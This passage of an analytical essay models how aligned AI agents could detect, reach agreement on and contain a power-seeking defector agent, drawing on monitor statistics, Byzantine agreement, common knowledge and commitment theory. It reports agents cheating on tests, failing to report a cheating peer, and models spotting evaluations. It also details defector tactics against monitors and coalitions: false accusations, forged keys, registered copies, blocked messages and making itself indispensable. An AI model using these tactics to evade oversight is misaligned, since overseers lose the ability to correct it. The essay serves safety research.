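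The monitor is fairly accurate, but most of the agents it flags are innocent because innocent agents far outnumber defectors. Before any report, the odds that a given agent is the defector are 1 to 999. The monitor is 95 times as likely to flag a defector as an innocent agent, so a flag multiplies these odds by 95. A flag from a second monitor multiplies them by 95 again, if the two monitors make mistakes independently.

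| Monitors that all flag one agent | Chance that it is the defector | Innocent agents they would all flag | Chance that they all flag a real defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 10 | 95% |
| Two | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Three | 99.9% | 0.001 | 86% |

How many reports the coalition should wait for depends on how harmful a mistake would be. With the payoffs used earlier, containing a real defector raises each member's payoff by 10, and joining lowers a member's payoff by 2. If containing an innocent agent is worth nothing and the others are sure to join, a member should join when the chance of guilt is above one in five. If the mistake also lowers each member's payoff by 10, because the group has shut down a useful partner, the chance must be above three in five. One report doesn't raise the chance of guilt above either threshold, but two independent reports raise it above both.

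It is much easier to identify the defector once somebody has noticed a particular offence. If C knows that A, B or D took the computing time, but not which, each starts with a one-in-three chance of being guilty, and a single report against one of them raises that agent's chance to about 98 per cent. Searching a whole population for anything suspicious is far less reliable. If the monitor checks everyone daily and its mistakes are independent from day to day, it will have flagged 63 per cent of innocent agents at least once after 100 days.

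The monitor's detection rate would have to come from tests, and a defector that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Models often recognise tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a monitor catches 95 per cent of defectors in tests but only 20 per cent outside them, the chance of guilt after two independent reports is 29 per cent, not 90.

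### Monitors that make the same mistakes

If the second monitor is an exact copy of the first and sees the same evidence, it may repeat the first one's mistakes. In that case, its report adds no information, and the chance of guilt stays at 9 per cent.

Most pairs of monitors make partly correlated errors. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each monitor wrongly flags an innocent agent with probability p, both do so with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 1 per cent, this is 1 in 10,000 if the errors are independent but about 31 in 10,000 if ρ is 0.3. If the monitors' failures to spot a real defector also have a correlation of 0.3, an agent flagged by both has only a 23 per cent chance of being guilty.

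Adding monitors helps little when their judgements are correlated. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance of their random error by n, but if every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging divides it by only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A hundred monitors with a correlation of 0.3 therefore reduce random error only about as much as 3.3 independent ones would. Adding more monitors cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, so a million would also be equivalent to about 3.3.

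Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of unanimous items.

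The average correlation was only slightly lower between models from different developers (0.39) than between models from the same developer (0.44). The highest correlation between any two models, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, found that variety mattered more. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed every individual judge.

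These tasks are very different from detecting theft or sabotage, and many of Kohli's items were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them. But people judged the same items, and Kohli estimates that ten of them were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. Adding humans to a panel of monitors may therefore bring in more variety than adding another model.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They analyze many agents that share one underlying model and find a limit on detection that more monitoring can't remove. They propose reducing dependence on any single model beforehand. The containing coalition therefore faces a tradeoff, because copies of one model would work together more easily, but their agreement that D is guilty would be much weaker evidence.

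### Mistake or malice

An agent that damages a shared system may be malfunctioning rather than defecting. If B corrupts a file because it misread its instructions, the coalition should repair B, especially if it needs B's help against D. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the rules but get things wrong, from adversarial ones, which break the rules. The paper assumes that other agents can't tell the two apart.

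Asking agents how confident they are doesn't help, because an adversary can lie about that too. Lee and colleagues tested this with groups of seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. Under an earlier method, which gave more weight to confident answers, the strong models' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85 to 17 per cent when every agent could talk to every other. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores the others' answers itself and discards up to three that score worse than its own. With this method, the strong models' accuracy went from 83 to 82 per cent.

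The method works because the agents can check an answer by thinking about the question. But C can't tell by reasoning alone whether D took the computing time. It needs logs or witnesses, and D may influence both.

### Reaching the same verdict

The third task is to reach the same verdict, a problem computer scientists have studied since around 1980. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may say anything to anyone. One general sends an order to the rest. All the loyal generals who receive it must do the same thing, and if the sender is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

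Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will agree if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose general X sends orders to Y and Z, and Z is the traitor. X tells both to attack, but Z tells Y that X said "retreat". Now suppose X is the traitor instead. X tells Y to attack and Z to retreat, and Z truthfully passes on what it heard. Y receives the same messages in both cases. It must obey X's order to attack when X is loyal, so it will also attack when X is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Z must obey the order to retreat, so Y attacks alone.

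The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let the loyal generals in a group of 3f agree despite f traitors. X, Y and Z could then each play f generals, so a single traitor among them would control f of the generals. The method would let the other two agree, which we know is impossible. So a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement.

Four agents are enough for the three loyal ones to agree despite one traitor. Suppose A sends its verdict on D, "act", to the other three. Each tells the others what A said, then adopts the majority version of the three it has. If D lies about what A said, B still has "act" from A and C against "wait" from D. If D is the sender and tells A, B and C different things, they exchange what they heard and apply the same rule to the same three versions. But members who share a verdict still won't act together unless each knows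 that the others share it.

The running example has four agents, one of them a defector, so it only just meets the requirement. If C also defected, the group would need seven agents, and adding E and F would bring it to only six. Lamport and colleagues show that rough agreement requires just as many agents, using the example of generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

The requirement depends on the number of agents, not their power. D's power of 10 gives it no more influence over the verdict than A has, unless D can pass itself off as several agents. If D registers four copies under different names, the group has four traitors and needs 13 members, nine of them honest. A group that wants to vote on verdicts must therefore control who can join.

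### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. If X signs "attack" for Y and "retreat" for Z, Y and Z can compare the messages. Only X could have signed both, so they know that X is the traitor. If Z lies and claims that X said "retreat", it can't produce a message with X's signature to prove it.

Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures, loyal generals can agree on what a sender reported no matter how many traitors there are. To outvote f traitors, the group still needs at least f + 1 honest members, or 2f + 1 in all. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, gives the same number as sufficient with signatures. The table also shows how many messages the method without signatures takes to settle a single report in the smallest group that works.

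| Traitors | Members needed without signatures | Messages per report without signatures | Members needed with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | 7 |

Signatures therefore help a good deal, but only if D can't forge them. An honest agent signs its messages with a secret key. D is the strongest agent in the group and may be good at breaking into other systems. If it steals B's key, it can make B appear to have sent conflicting messages, and the others will have what looks like proof against B.

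### How a defector can accuse others

D can accuse an innocent agent without forging anything. It can sign a statement that B stole the computing time and send the same statement to everyone. The agreement procedure will then work correctly, but it will establish only that D accused B.

If honest agents never accuse anyone wrongly and there are at most f traitors, the group can safely convict an agent that f + 1 others accuse, since at least one of the accusers must be honest. With one defector, A and B together can convict D, and D can't convict B on its own. But the rule requires two witnesses. If only B saw the theft, D can accuse B in return, and A and C will need other evidence to tell which accusation is true.

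Honest agents also make mistakes, which D can exploit. In the population of 1,000, a monitor flags about ten innocent agents. If D can see those flags, it can add its own report against any of the ten. The group will then think that agent 90 per cent likely to be guilty. Agents can prevent this by submitting their reports before they see anyone else's. D would then have to guess which innocent agent to accuse, and would pick one the monitor had flagged only about 1 per cent of the time.

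Groups whose members score one another are open to the same kind of attack. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) consider evaluators that give honest agents' answers zero and dishonest agents' answers full marks. They propose combining the scores by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When each evaluator gives a single number, this is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest agents rate B's trustworthiness at 80 out of 100 and two dishonest ones rate it at 0. The average is 48, but the median is 80. The defence fails if most evaluators are dishonest, so here too D would gain by registering copies of itself.

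### Whether language models can agree

The classical results assume that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and that agents can tell when a message is missing. Well-built network software can nearly meet these assumptions, though a missing message is harder to tell from a late one when reply times vary. Jo and Park therefore recommend generous time limits, which also mean waiting longer for an agent that is deliberately silent.

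The less realistic assumption is that honest agents carry out the procedure exactly. Ordinary programs that apply the same rule to the same messages will reach the same result, but language models choose their words partly at random and can misapply a rule, so two honest agents may reach different verdicts from the same messages. The limit of f traitors is also hard to guarantee when agents share a model, because one flaw could make many fail together.

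Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested language models on a very simple version of the problem. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and didn't care which number the group chose. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their proposals and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

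With no traitors, the groups succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 games. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Telling the agents that there might be traitors also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4 per cent to 59.1 per cent.

In further games, Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four traitors to eight honest agents, and even one traitor greatly reduced the success rate. These traitors were weaker than those in the classical problem because they had to send everyone the same message. They seldom got the honest agents to agree on a wrong number, and most failures came from running out of time. If containment goes the same way, A, B and C are more likely to keep talking while D grows than to blame the wrong agent. Warning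 them about D could also slow them down.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that a little ordinary code solved much of this problem. Their groups had 15 honest agents running a small Llama model and played a similar game. Before each honest agent saw the latest proposals, a filter removed the highest and lowest few. In one test it removed six from each end, as if there were six traitors. Groups with the filter agreed in all ten trials, whether there were actually no traitors, two or four. Without it, they agreed in 60 per cent of trials with no traitors, 30 per cent with two and 20 per cent with four.

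The traitors were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter was bound to catch them. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler adversary could propose numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals. Both experiments also used small models, and today's leading models may agree more reliably. Still, agents that follow prompts are not guaranteed to agree even when a correct procedure exists, so it seems safer to have ordinary software do the counting and the models assess the evidence.

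Trimming the highest and lowest values or taking a median requires values that can be ranked, so neither method works directly on a list of suspects. Each agent could instead score every suspect on how likely it is to be guilty, and the software could then trim each suspect's scores or take their median.

### Whether agents report a cheating peer

A coalition can't weigh evidence that its members don't share. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran a randomised experiment on whether AI agents report a teammate that cheats. They used seven models as they stood in November 2026. Each of 420 teams had three agents running the same model and a fourth that followed a script. The three worked on coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions, so honest code couldn't pass all five.

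In 140 of the teams, the scripted agent announced in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code to pass a faulty test. Ozer and colleagues told half of these teams, in their instructions, that a human auditor reviewed the chat. They then checked whether the other agents' final reports to their users mentioned the cheating.

The share of agents that reported the cheating was 29.0 per cent without the auditor and 31.0 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheating in 90.0 per cent of cases without the auditor and 96.7 per cent with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7 per cent either way. The other five models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, reported it in 0 to 20 per cent of cases.

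Some of the agents that said nothing didn't know about the cheating. Only 332 of the 420 agents opened the scripted agent's message, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did, because it handed in its work as soon as its own tests passed. The overall reporting rate rises to about 38 per cent among the agents that read the message. The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated on their own tasks. A model that takes the same shortcut may not think it worth reporting, though seven models are too few to establish this.

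The agents rarely raised the matter with one another. Agents in only nine of the 140 teams posted anything in the chat, and just two, both running Claude Opus, urged the cheater to confess. One wrote, "you should probably tell your user about yours too". Their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks, which may explain much of the silence. But a report that goes only to the user wouldn't be enough for containment. If A tells only its principal about D, B and C won't find out unless the principal passes it on.

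The experiment made detection and attribution as easy as possible, since the cheater confessed. But the offence was minor and nobody had asked the agents to watch for it, so they might be more willing to report an attempt to seize power. The differences between models would still matter a great deal to a coalition that waits for two reports before acting. Suppose A, B and C all see D commit an offence and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 0.9 probability of reporting, at least two reports will arrive 97 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.2, the highest rate among the other five models, this falls to about 10 per cent.

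## Communication and common knowledge before joint action

Suppose A, B and C have each read the logs and concluded that D took the computing time. They may still do nothing, because the coalition needs all three. C will act only if it expects A and B to act, and they will act only if they expect C to.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates why the later steps matter with a puzzle about muddy children. In the simplest case, two children each have mud on their forehead and can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and neither ever can.

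Suppose he first announces to both that at least one child is muddy. Each answers "no" to his first question. Each then realises that the other would have answered "yes" on seeing a clean forehead, so both answer "yes" to the second. Both already knew what he announced, but now each also knows that the other knows it. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Similarly, one public warning about D can achieve more than three private ones.

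### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the standard example in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. Their generals communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will.

Suppose that in the running example A and B run on one server and decide together, so they act as one party, and C can reach them only over a network that sometimes loses messages. A and B send C the message "act at noon". They can't tell whether it arrived, so they won't act until C replies. C replies, but can't tell whether the reply arrived, and knows that A and B won't act without it. C therefore needs A and B to confirm that they got the reply, and they in turn need C to confirm that it got their confirmation.

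When messages can be lost, no number of confirmations can guarantee that both sides act or neither does. Suppose some plan did guarantee this, and consider the case in which they act after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so the sender would act either way. The other side must therefore act even if the message is lost, which means both would act after one fewer delivered message, contradicting the assumption that this case had the fewest. The only remaining possibility is that they act with no messages delivered, but then C would have to act without ever having heard of the plan.

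Halpern and Moses prove that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that agents can't gain it through messages that may get lost or have no limit on how late they arrive. Even with reliable delivery, if a message without a timestamp takes either no time or exactly one second, each further level of "I know that you know" takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. With a shared clock, the sender can timestamp the message, and if everyone knows that messages arrive within a second, its contents are common knowledge one second after it is sent.

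The impossibility result depends on requiring certainty. Suppose A and B send the order ten times and act at noon regardless, while C acts if it receives any copy. If each copy has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost, the chance that C misses all ten is one in ten billion. Halpern and Moses accept that such a plan can work with high probability. But if D can cut the cable, it can block all the copies at once, so independence is a poor assumption.

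### Rubinstein's email game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that agents who don't insist on certainty can also fail to act together. In a version of his game adapted to the running example, A and B's computer automatically sends C a message if D has committed an offence. C's computer automatically confirms it, A and B's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has the same small probability ε of being lost. Each side then sees how many messages it received and decides whether to act.

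Suppose D retaliates against anyone who moves without the others, so that each side needs more than a three-in-five chance that the other will act. The argument goes one message at a time:

1. If C receives nothing, it stays put, because offences are rare and D is probably innocent.
2. If A and B know of an offence but get no reply, either their message or C's reply went missing. The chance that it was their own message is 1/(2 − ε), which is slightly more than half. They therefore think it more likely than not that C will stay put, and they do the same.
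3. If C receives one message but no confirmation of its reply, it reasons in the same way about A and B, and also stays put.

The same step applies after 20 messages or 2,000, so nobody ever acts.

This result depends on the payoffs. Without retaliation, each side needs only a one-in-five chance that the other will act. A and B can then act as soon as they learn of the offence, because even without a reply there is almost an even chance that C heard them. A shared objective also makes joint action possible, even if D retaliates. With the payoffs used earlier, C then needs a one-in-five chance that the pair will act, and the pair needs a two-in-five chance that C will, both below a half. Doing nothing remains an equilibrium in both cases, but it is no longer the only one.

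More meetings don't necessarily help. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way makes coordination possible, if messages fail rarely enough. In the running example, a mediator could write once to each side, with a one-in-ten chance of losing each message. A side that receives its message is then 90 per cent sure that the other has too, well above three in five.

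### When agents differ slightly about the defector's strength

Agents that communicate perfectly may still have slightly different estimates of D's strength. Economists study this with global games, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate reading of the situation. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, use a simple version with a very large number of agents. An attempt succeeds if the share of agents acting is at least r, the defector's resilience. An agent that acts gets 1 − c if the attempt succeeds and −c if it fails, where c is what the agent gives up by acting. An agent that stays out gets 0.

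If everyone knows r exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone acts and one in which nobody does. If agents instead read r with small private errors, only one equilibrium remains. Suppose each agent acts when its reading is below some cutoff. For an agent whose reading is at the cutoff, the others will act if their readings are lower than its own. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that this agent should treat every share of the others, from none to all, as equally likely to have lower readings, because its own reading doesn't indicate where it ranks. The chance that at least a share r will act is therefore 1 − r. An agent at the cutoff must be indifferent between acting and staying out, so 1 − r equals c, and the cutoff is 1 − c.

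If c is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.6.

| Resilience of the defector | Everyone knows r exactly | Private readings with tiny errors |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.6 | All act or nobody acts | All act |
| Between 0.6 and 1 | All act or nobody acts | Nobody acts |
| Above 1 | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |

The agents therefore don't act against any defector with a resilience between 0.6 and 1, although together they could defeat it. Making their private readings more accurate doesn't help, because the cutoff stays at 1 − c however small the errors become. But lowering the cost c from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the cutoff to 0.8.

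The same reasoning works for three agents that must all act. An agent's reading is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so an agent at the cutoff has a one-in-three chance that both others will act. By the thresholds above, that is enough for self-interested agents to act when D can't retaliate, but not when it can. Agents with a shared objective would act in both cases. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) proves that cutoff strategies form an equilibrium in a finite group whose members estimate the situation from noisy counts, which could be counts of suspicious events.

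A failed attempt makes the next one harder. When Angeletos and colleagues let agents try repeatedly, everyone learns from the defector's survival that it isn't very weak. There is then always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again, and another attempt becomes possible only after the agents have learned enough new information. The defector could therefore be safer after surviving an attack, even if it is no stronger.

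The agents could also compare readings before they act. Morris and Shin find that two players can report their readings honestly and reach the best outcome if a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's action. Otherwise, each wants to encourage the other to act even when it plans to stay out, so neither can rely on the other's report. Self-interested agents would be tempted to mislead each other in this way against a D of 6, where an agent gains by free-riding, but agents with a shared objective have no reason to.

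### Public signals and agreed rules

If A, B and C all see the same published estimate of D's resilience, each learns something about D and also about what the others have seen. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers make obvious statements.

Public information can restore both equilibria. In the model used by Angeletos and colleagues, a single outcome is guaranteed only if private readings are much more precise than public information. If the public estimate has a typical error of 0.1, the private readings can have a typical error of at most 0.025. If their error is larger, the agents may unite against a defector with a resilience of 0.8, but they may also fail to act against a much weaker one. D would benefit from being the one who publishes the public estimate.

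An agreed rule can also settle when to act. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models citizens who must police a ruler. The ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If he violates one group's rights, he fails if both groups resist, but if only the victims resist, the violation stands and they are worse off for having resisted. The groups may disagree about what counts as a violation, and the ruler can share the proceeds with one of them. Weingast argues that citizens have difficulty resolving such differences without central coordination. A constitution or a pact between leaders can help by specifying in advance which acts everyone will resist. The ruler then respects those limits out of self-interest.

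Suppose the victim of each offence by D loses 10 and nobody else loses anything, while responding takes 2 from each of the three agents. If the agents consider each offence separately, only the victim has a reason to act, and it can't win alone. But if D will attack each agent in turn, an agent that joins all three responses loses 6 and avoids losing 10. A rule that treats an attack on one as an attack on all therefore benefits each agent, provided each expects the others to follow it.

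*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to societies without a central enforcer. Ordinary people can punish offenders by refusing to deal with them, but they need a shared way to decide what is punishable. An institution can provide one without punishing anyone itself, if its rules are stable, open, universal and clear. Developers could publish such rules for AI agents without building an enforcer stronger than D.

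Even when agents have agreed on rules, they can disagree about whether a particular act breaks them. Calvert and Johnson (1998) argue in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics* that living under a constitution involves an unending series of coordination problems, because no earlier solution is a perfect guide to the next case. For example, the rules might forbid D to take B's computing time without permission, but D might persuade an administrator to reassign it. A, B and C would then have to reach a new agreement about whether this was a violation.

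The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban apply similar reasoning to bystanders. In their 2013 theory, moral judgement helps people who witness a dispute choose the same side. Suppose D attacks A. If B and C both back the stronger party, D's side has 19 units of power to A's 3. If they back their friends, and C is a friend of D, D's side has 15 to A and B's 7. If they oppose whoever committed a forbidden act, in this case D, they join A, and the three have 12 to D's 10. Backing the strong avoids damaging fights but lets the strongest do whatever they want, while backing friends can split the group into evenly matched camps. A rule about acts avoids both problems, as long as everyone agrees on what happened. But an unjust rule can coordinate people just as well, so agents must also choose the right rule.

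### How a defector can disrupt coordination

D could cut the channels between the aligned agents. The coordinated attack result assumes that nobody acts if no message arrives, so the agents could instead agree in advance to act at noon if they lose contact. D would then gain nothing by silencing everyone. But such a plan is hard to call off. Halpern and Moses's theorem implies that if the plan guarantees joint action when every message fails, no message can guarantee that both sides will hold back. D can exploit this by blocking messages in only one direction. If A and B still hear from C but C hears nothing from them, A and B hold back and C acts alone.

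D could also send false messages. Signatures make it harder to impersonate B, but they don't help if B itself has come under D's influence. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies this danger with language models playing a stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a risky joint project, Stag, and a safe option, Hare. The project succeeds if at least M of the N players choose Stag. Players choose in turn and can see public reports of earlier choices, but some players are corrupt. The paper compares the models' decisions with a simple rule of choosing Stag only if the estimated level of cooperation is above a cutoff. Under this rule, false reports of low cooperation can become true by leading players to choose Hare. In the running example, suppose that D retaliates and C thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A and B will both join. A false report that lowers C's estimate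 to just under 60 per cent is enough to stop C from joining.

D could stay close to the limit of what the others tolerate. Suppose three agents agree to act when D has taken more than 100 hours of computing time, but each measures this separately and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. If D takes exactly 100 hours, all three will think it has passed the limit only one time in eight, assuming their errors are independent. They can avoid this by reading the total from one shared record. The limit should also apply to the total D has taken, because a limit on each theft would let D start again from zero every time. It must be low, because D may gain power with each theft.

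### What changes when the agents are software

Perfect simultaneity matters less when agents communicate quickly. Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge in which everyone learns a fact within a short, fixed interval of one another. If a broadcast reaches A, B and C within 50 milliseconds of one another, they can all act within about the same interval. That is good enough if D takes longer to respond, but D may be very fast too.

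Shared records could help even more. Halpern and Moses note that when processors base their knowledge on the same memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A shared log comes close to this, but only if D can't alter it and every agent reads it. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, some agents didn't open their teammate's message.

Agents that are copies of one model may coordinate without messages, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested this in about 53,000 games between copies of the same language model. The researchers ran each two-player game 12 to 30 times and each team game eight or nine times, rotating the labels on the actions. In stag hunts and other games where the players did best by choosing the same action, two copies tended to do so, which raised their joint payoff. In games where they needed to choose different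 actions, thinking alike hurt them. Copies should therefore do better against a D of 10, when all must join, than against a D of 6, when two should act and one should stay at home.

This advantage may not extend beyond pairs. In the coordination games, the models did better than a Nash equilibrium in pairs (a score of 0.13) but worse in teams (−0.12). A coalition of three copies therefore shouldn't rely on similarity alone.

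A coalition of different models can also fail because some cooperate less readily than others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers and generations, and finds that they differ more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Its tests include two stag hunts. In the standard one, both players get 4 if both choose Stag and 2 if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the one that chose Stag gets nothing and the other gets 3. Choosing Stag is worthwhile only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too. The riskier version adds 1 to every payoff except the zero, which raises that threshold to three-quarters. If A and B come from developers whose models cooperate readily and C does not, C's caution alone can prevent the coalition from stopping D.

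*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models can be good at cooperating but poor at coordinating. In one comparison, three models cooperated at least as much as a typical person in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other. They did poorly, however, in a game where two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. Performance improved significantly with a prompt called SCoT, which asks the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Developers could easily make this change before a crisis.

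The survey also describes GPT-4, an older model, as unusually unforgiving, because it stopped cooperating for good after the other player defected once. If C behaved like this, it could mistake one lost message for a broken promise and stop cooperating with A and B. Current models may be more forgiving, but developers should test how a coalition recovers from an accident as well as whether it can form.

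## Commitments to act against the defector

Suppose D has already used up the computing time it stole, and A, B and C all know that D stole it. Containing D would lower each of their payoffs by 2 and wouldn't bring the time back. If D is unlikely to steal again, they may as well do nothing. But if D could predict this, it had no reason not to steal. The three would have been safer if they had committed before the theft to responding, when the threat could still have deterred D.

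### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a step an agent takes now that removes some of its later options or makes them less attractive. C commits itself if it installs a program that will automatically cut off D's access, or if it hands over a deposit that it will lose by staying out. Promising A and B to help isn't enough, because C can break a promise without penalty. C also remains free to do something else if A merely predicts correctly that C will join, or if A and C merely share a preference. If both want what is best for people, for example, both can decide after the theft that punishing D is not worth the trouble.

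Kalai et al. (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. Their examples include a player who has a representative play the game under instructions the player can't take back, and a shop that advertises that it will match any competitor's price.

A commitment can deter D only if D learns of it before acting. Suppose D gains 5 from a theft that goes unpunished and ends up 20 worse off if the others contain it. D should then steal unless it thinks the chance of containment is above one in five. The threat therefore doesn't have to be certain, but D must take it seriously. D will do so only if, after a theft, the others would find containment worthwhile or couldn't avoid carrying it out.

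### When aligned agents would back down

Alignment can make a threat to contain a defector less credible. Suppose D schedules treatment for several hospitals, and shutting it down would do patients harm worth 40. With the payoffs used earlier, A, B and C would together gain 30 from containing D and give up 6, for a net gain of 24. Agents that cared only about their own payoffs would contain D, since each would gain 8, but agents that also counted the harm to patients would not, because 24 is less than 40. D therefore has good reason to make itself indispensable before it defects.

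This weakness is central to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional scenario written with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the scenario, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, build up conventional and biological weapons. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. But their aligned opponent, Elara-3, wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is unwilling to risk losing everything, so it agrees to a deal that gives the misaligned AIs three quarters of the resources beyond Earth.

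The scenario is fictional, but its bargaining is plausible. If Elara-3 had visibly committed itself to refusing such demands, the other two might have gained nothing by threatening it. But if they had attacked anyway, the commitment would have led to war instead of a bad bargain. Since people would bear most of that risk, the agents' principals should decide whether to take it.

### Repeated dealings and broken contracts

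Agents that expect to meet again can punish one another later, which may make a threat against D worth carrying out. Suppose cooperation among A, B and C is worth 1 to each of them in every round, and an agent that fails to help against D loses this permanently. Let δ be the value an agent places today on one unit in the next round. Future cooperation is worth δ/(1 − δ). Helping against D lowers an agent's payoff by 2, so the agent does at least as well by helping when δ is at least two thirds, even if punishing D restores nothing.

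This works for petty theft, but not if D's next move could leave it in control, because then there would be no later rounds to worry about.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied both situations in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time, but the rules don't require them to keep their agreements. The researchers let pairs of AI players that previously couldn't communicate sign contracts for the next turn. A contract was a promise of peace under one system and specified each side's exact moves under the other.

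Players that could sign binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as players that couldn't. But when contracts weren't binding, players that broke them whenever it looked advantageous won two to three times as often as players that always kept them.

Kramár and colleagues then tried two defences. Some players refused to negotiate further with a player that had broken a contract. Others sanctioned it, choosing moves to lower its chance of winning as well as to raise their own. Sanctions worked better. When most players were willing to impose them, the contract breakers won less often than the sanctioners.

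A player that waited longer to cheat did better. The researchers tuned it to keep its contracts until the gain from breaking one was large and the others had little power left to retaliate. Against six sanctioning players, it kept at least 99.7 per cent of its contracts, and when it broke one, it did so on average about four fifths of the way through the game. It won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than the sanctioners overall, but it won more than half of the games in which it cheated.

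D could likewise keep every agreement until it no longer had to. A, B and C should therefore worry less about D's record than about whether they will still be able to punish it later. The sanctions were not fully stable either, because punishing a cheater sets the punisher back, so players that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating themselves. The experiment was also easier than containment in one respect, because the cheater began each game no stronger than the other players.

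*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains that Meta AI's Cicero, another Diplomacy system from 2022, used a language model to negotiate in ordinary English, while some earlier agents had used a simplified code. This brought the game closer to real negotiation, but Cicero was not a test of sanctions.

### Deposits and quorum pledges

An agent that leaves a deposit, or bond, loses it by backing out. If C leaves a deposit of 3 with an outside party, joining at a loss of 2 is better for C than staying out, even after the harm is done. The deposit also raises the bribe D must offer a self-interested C to stay out, from just over 8 to just over 11. The outside party must be out of D's reach and able to tell whether C joined.

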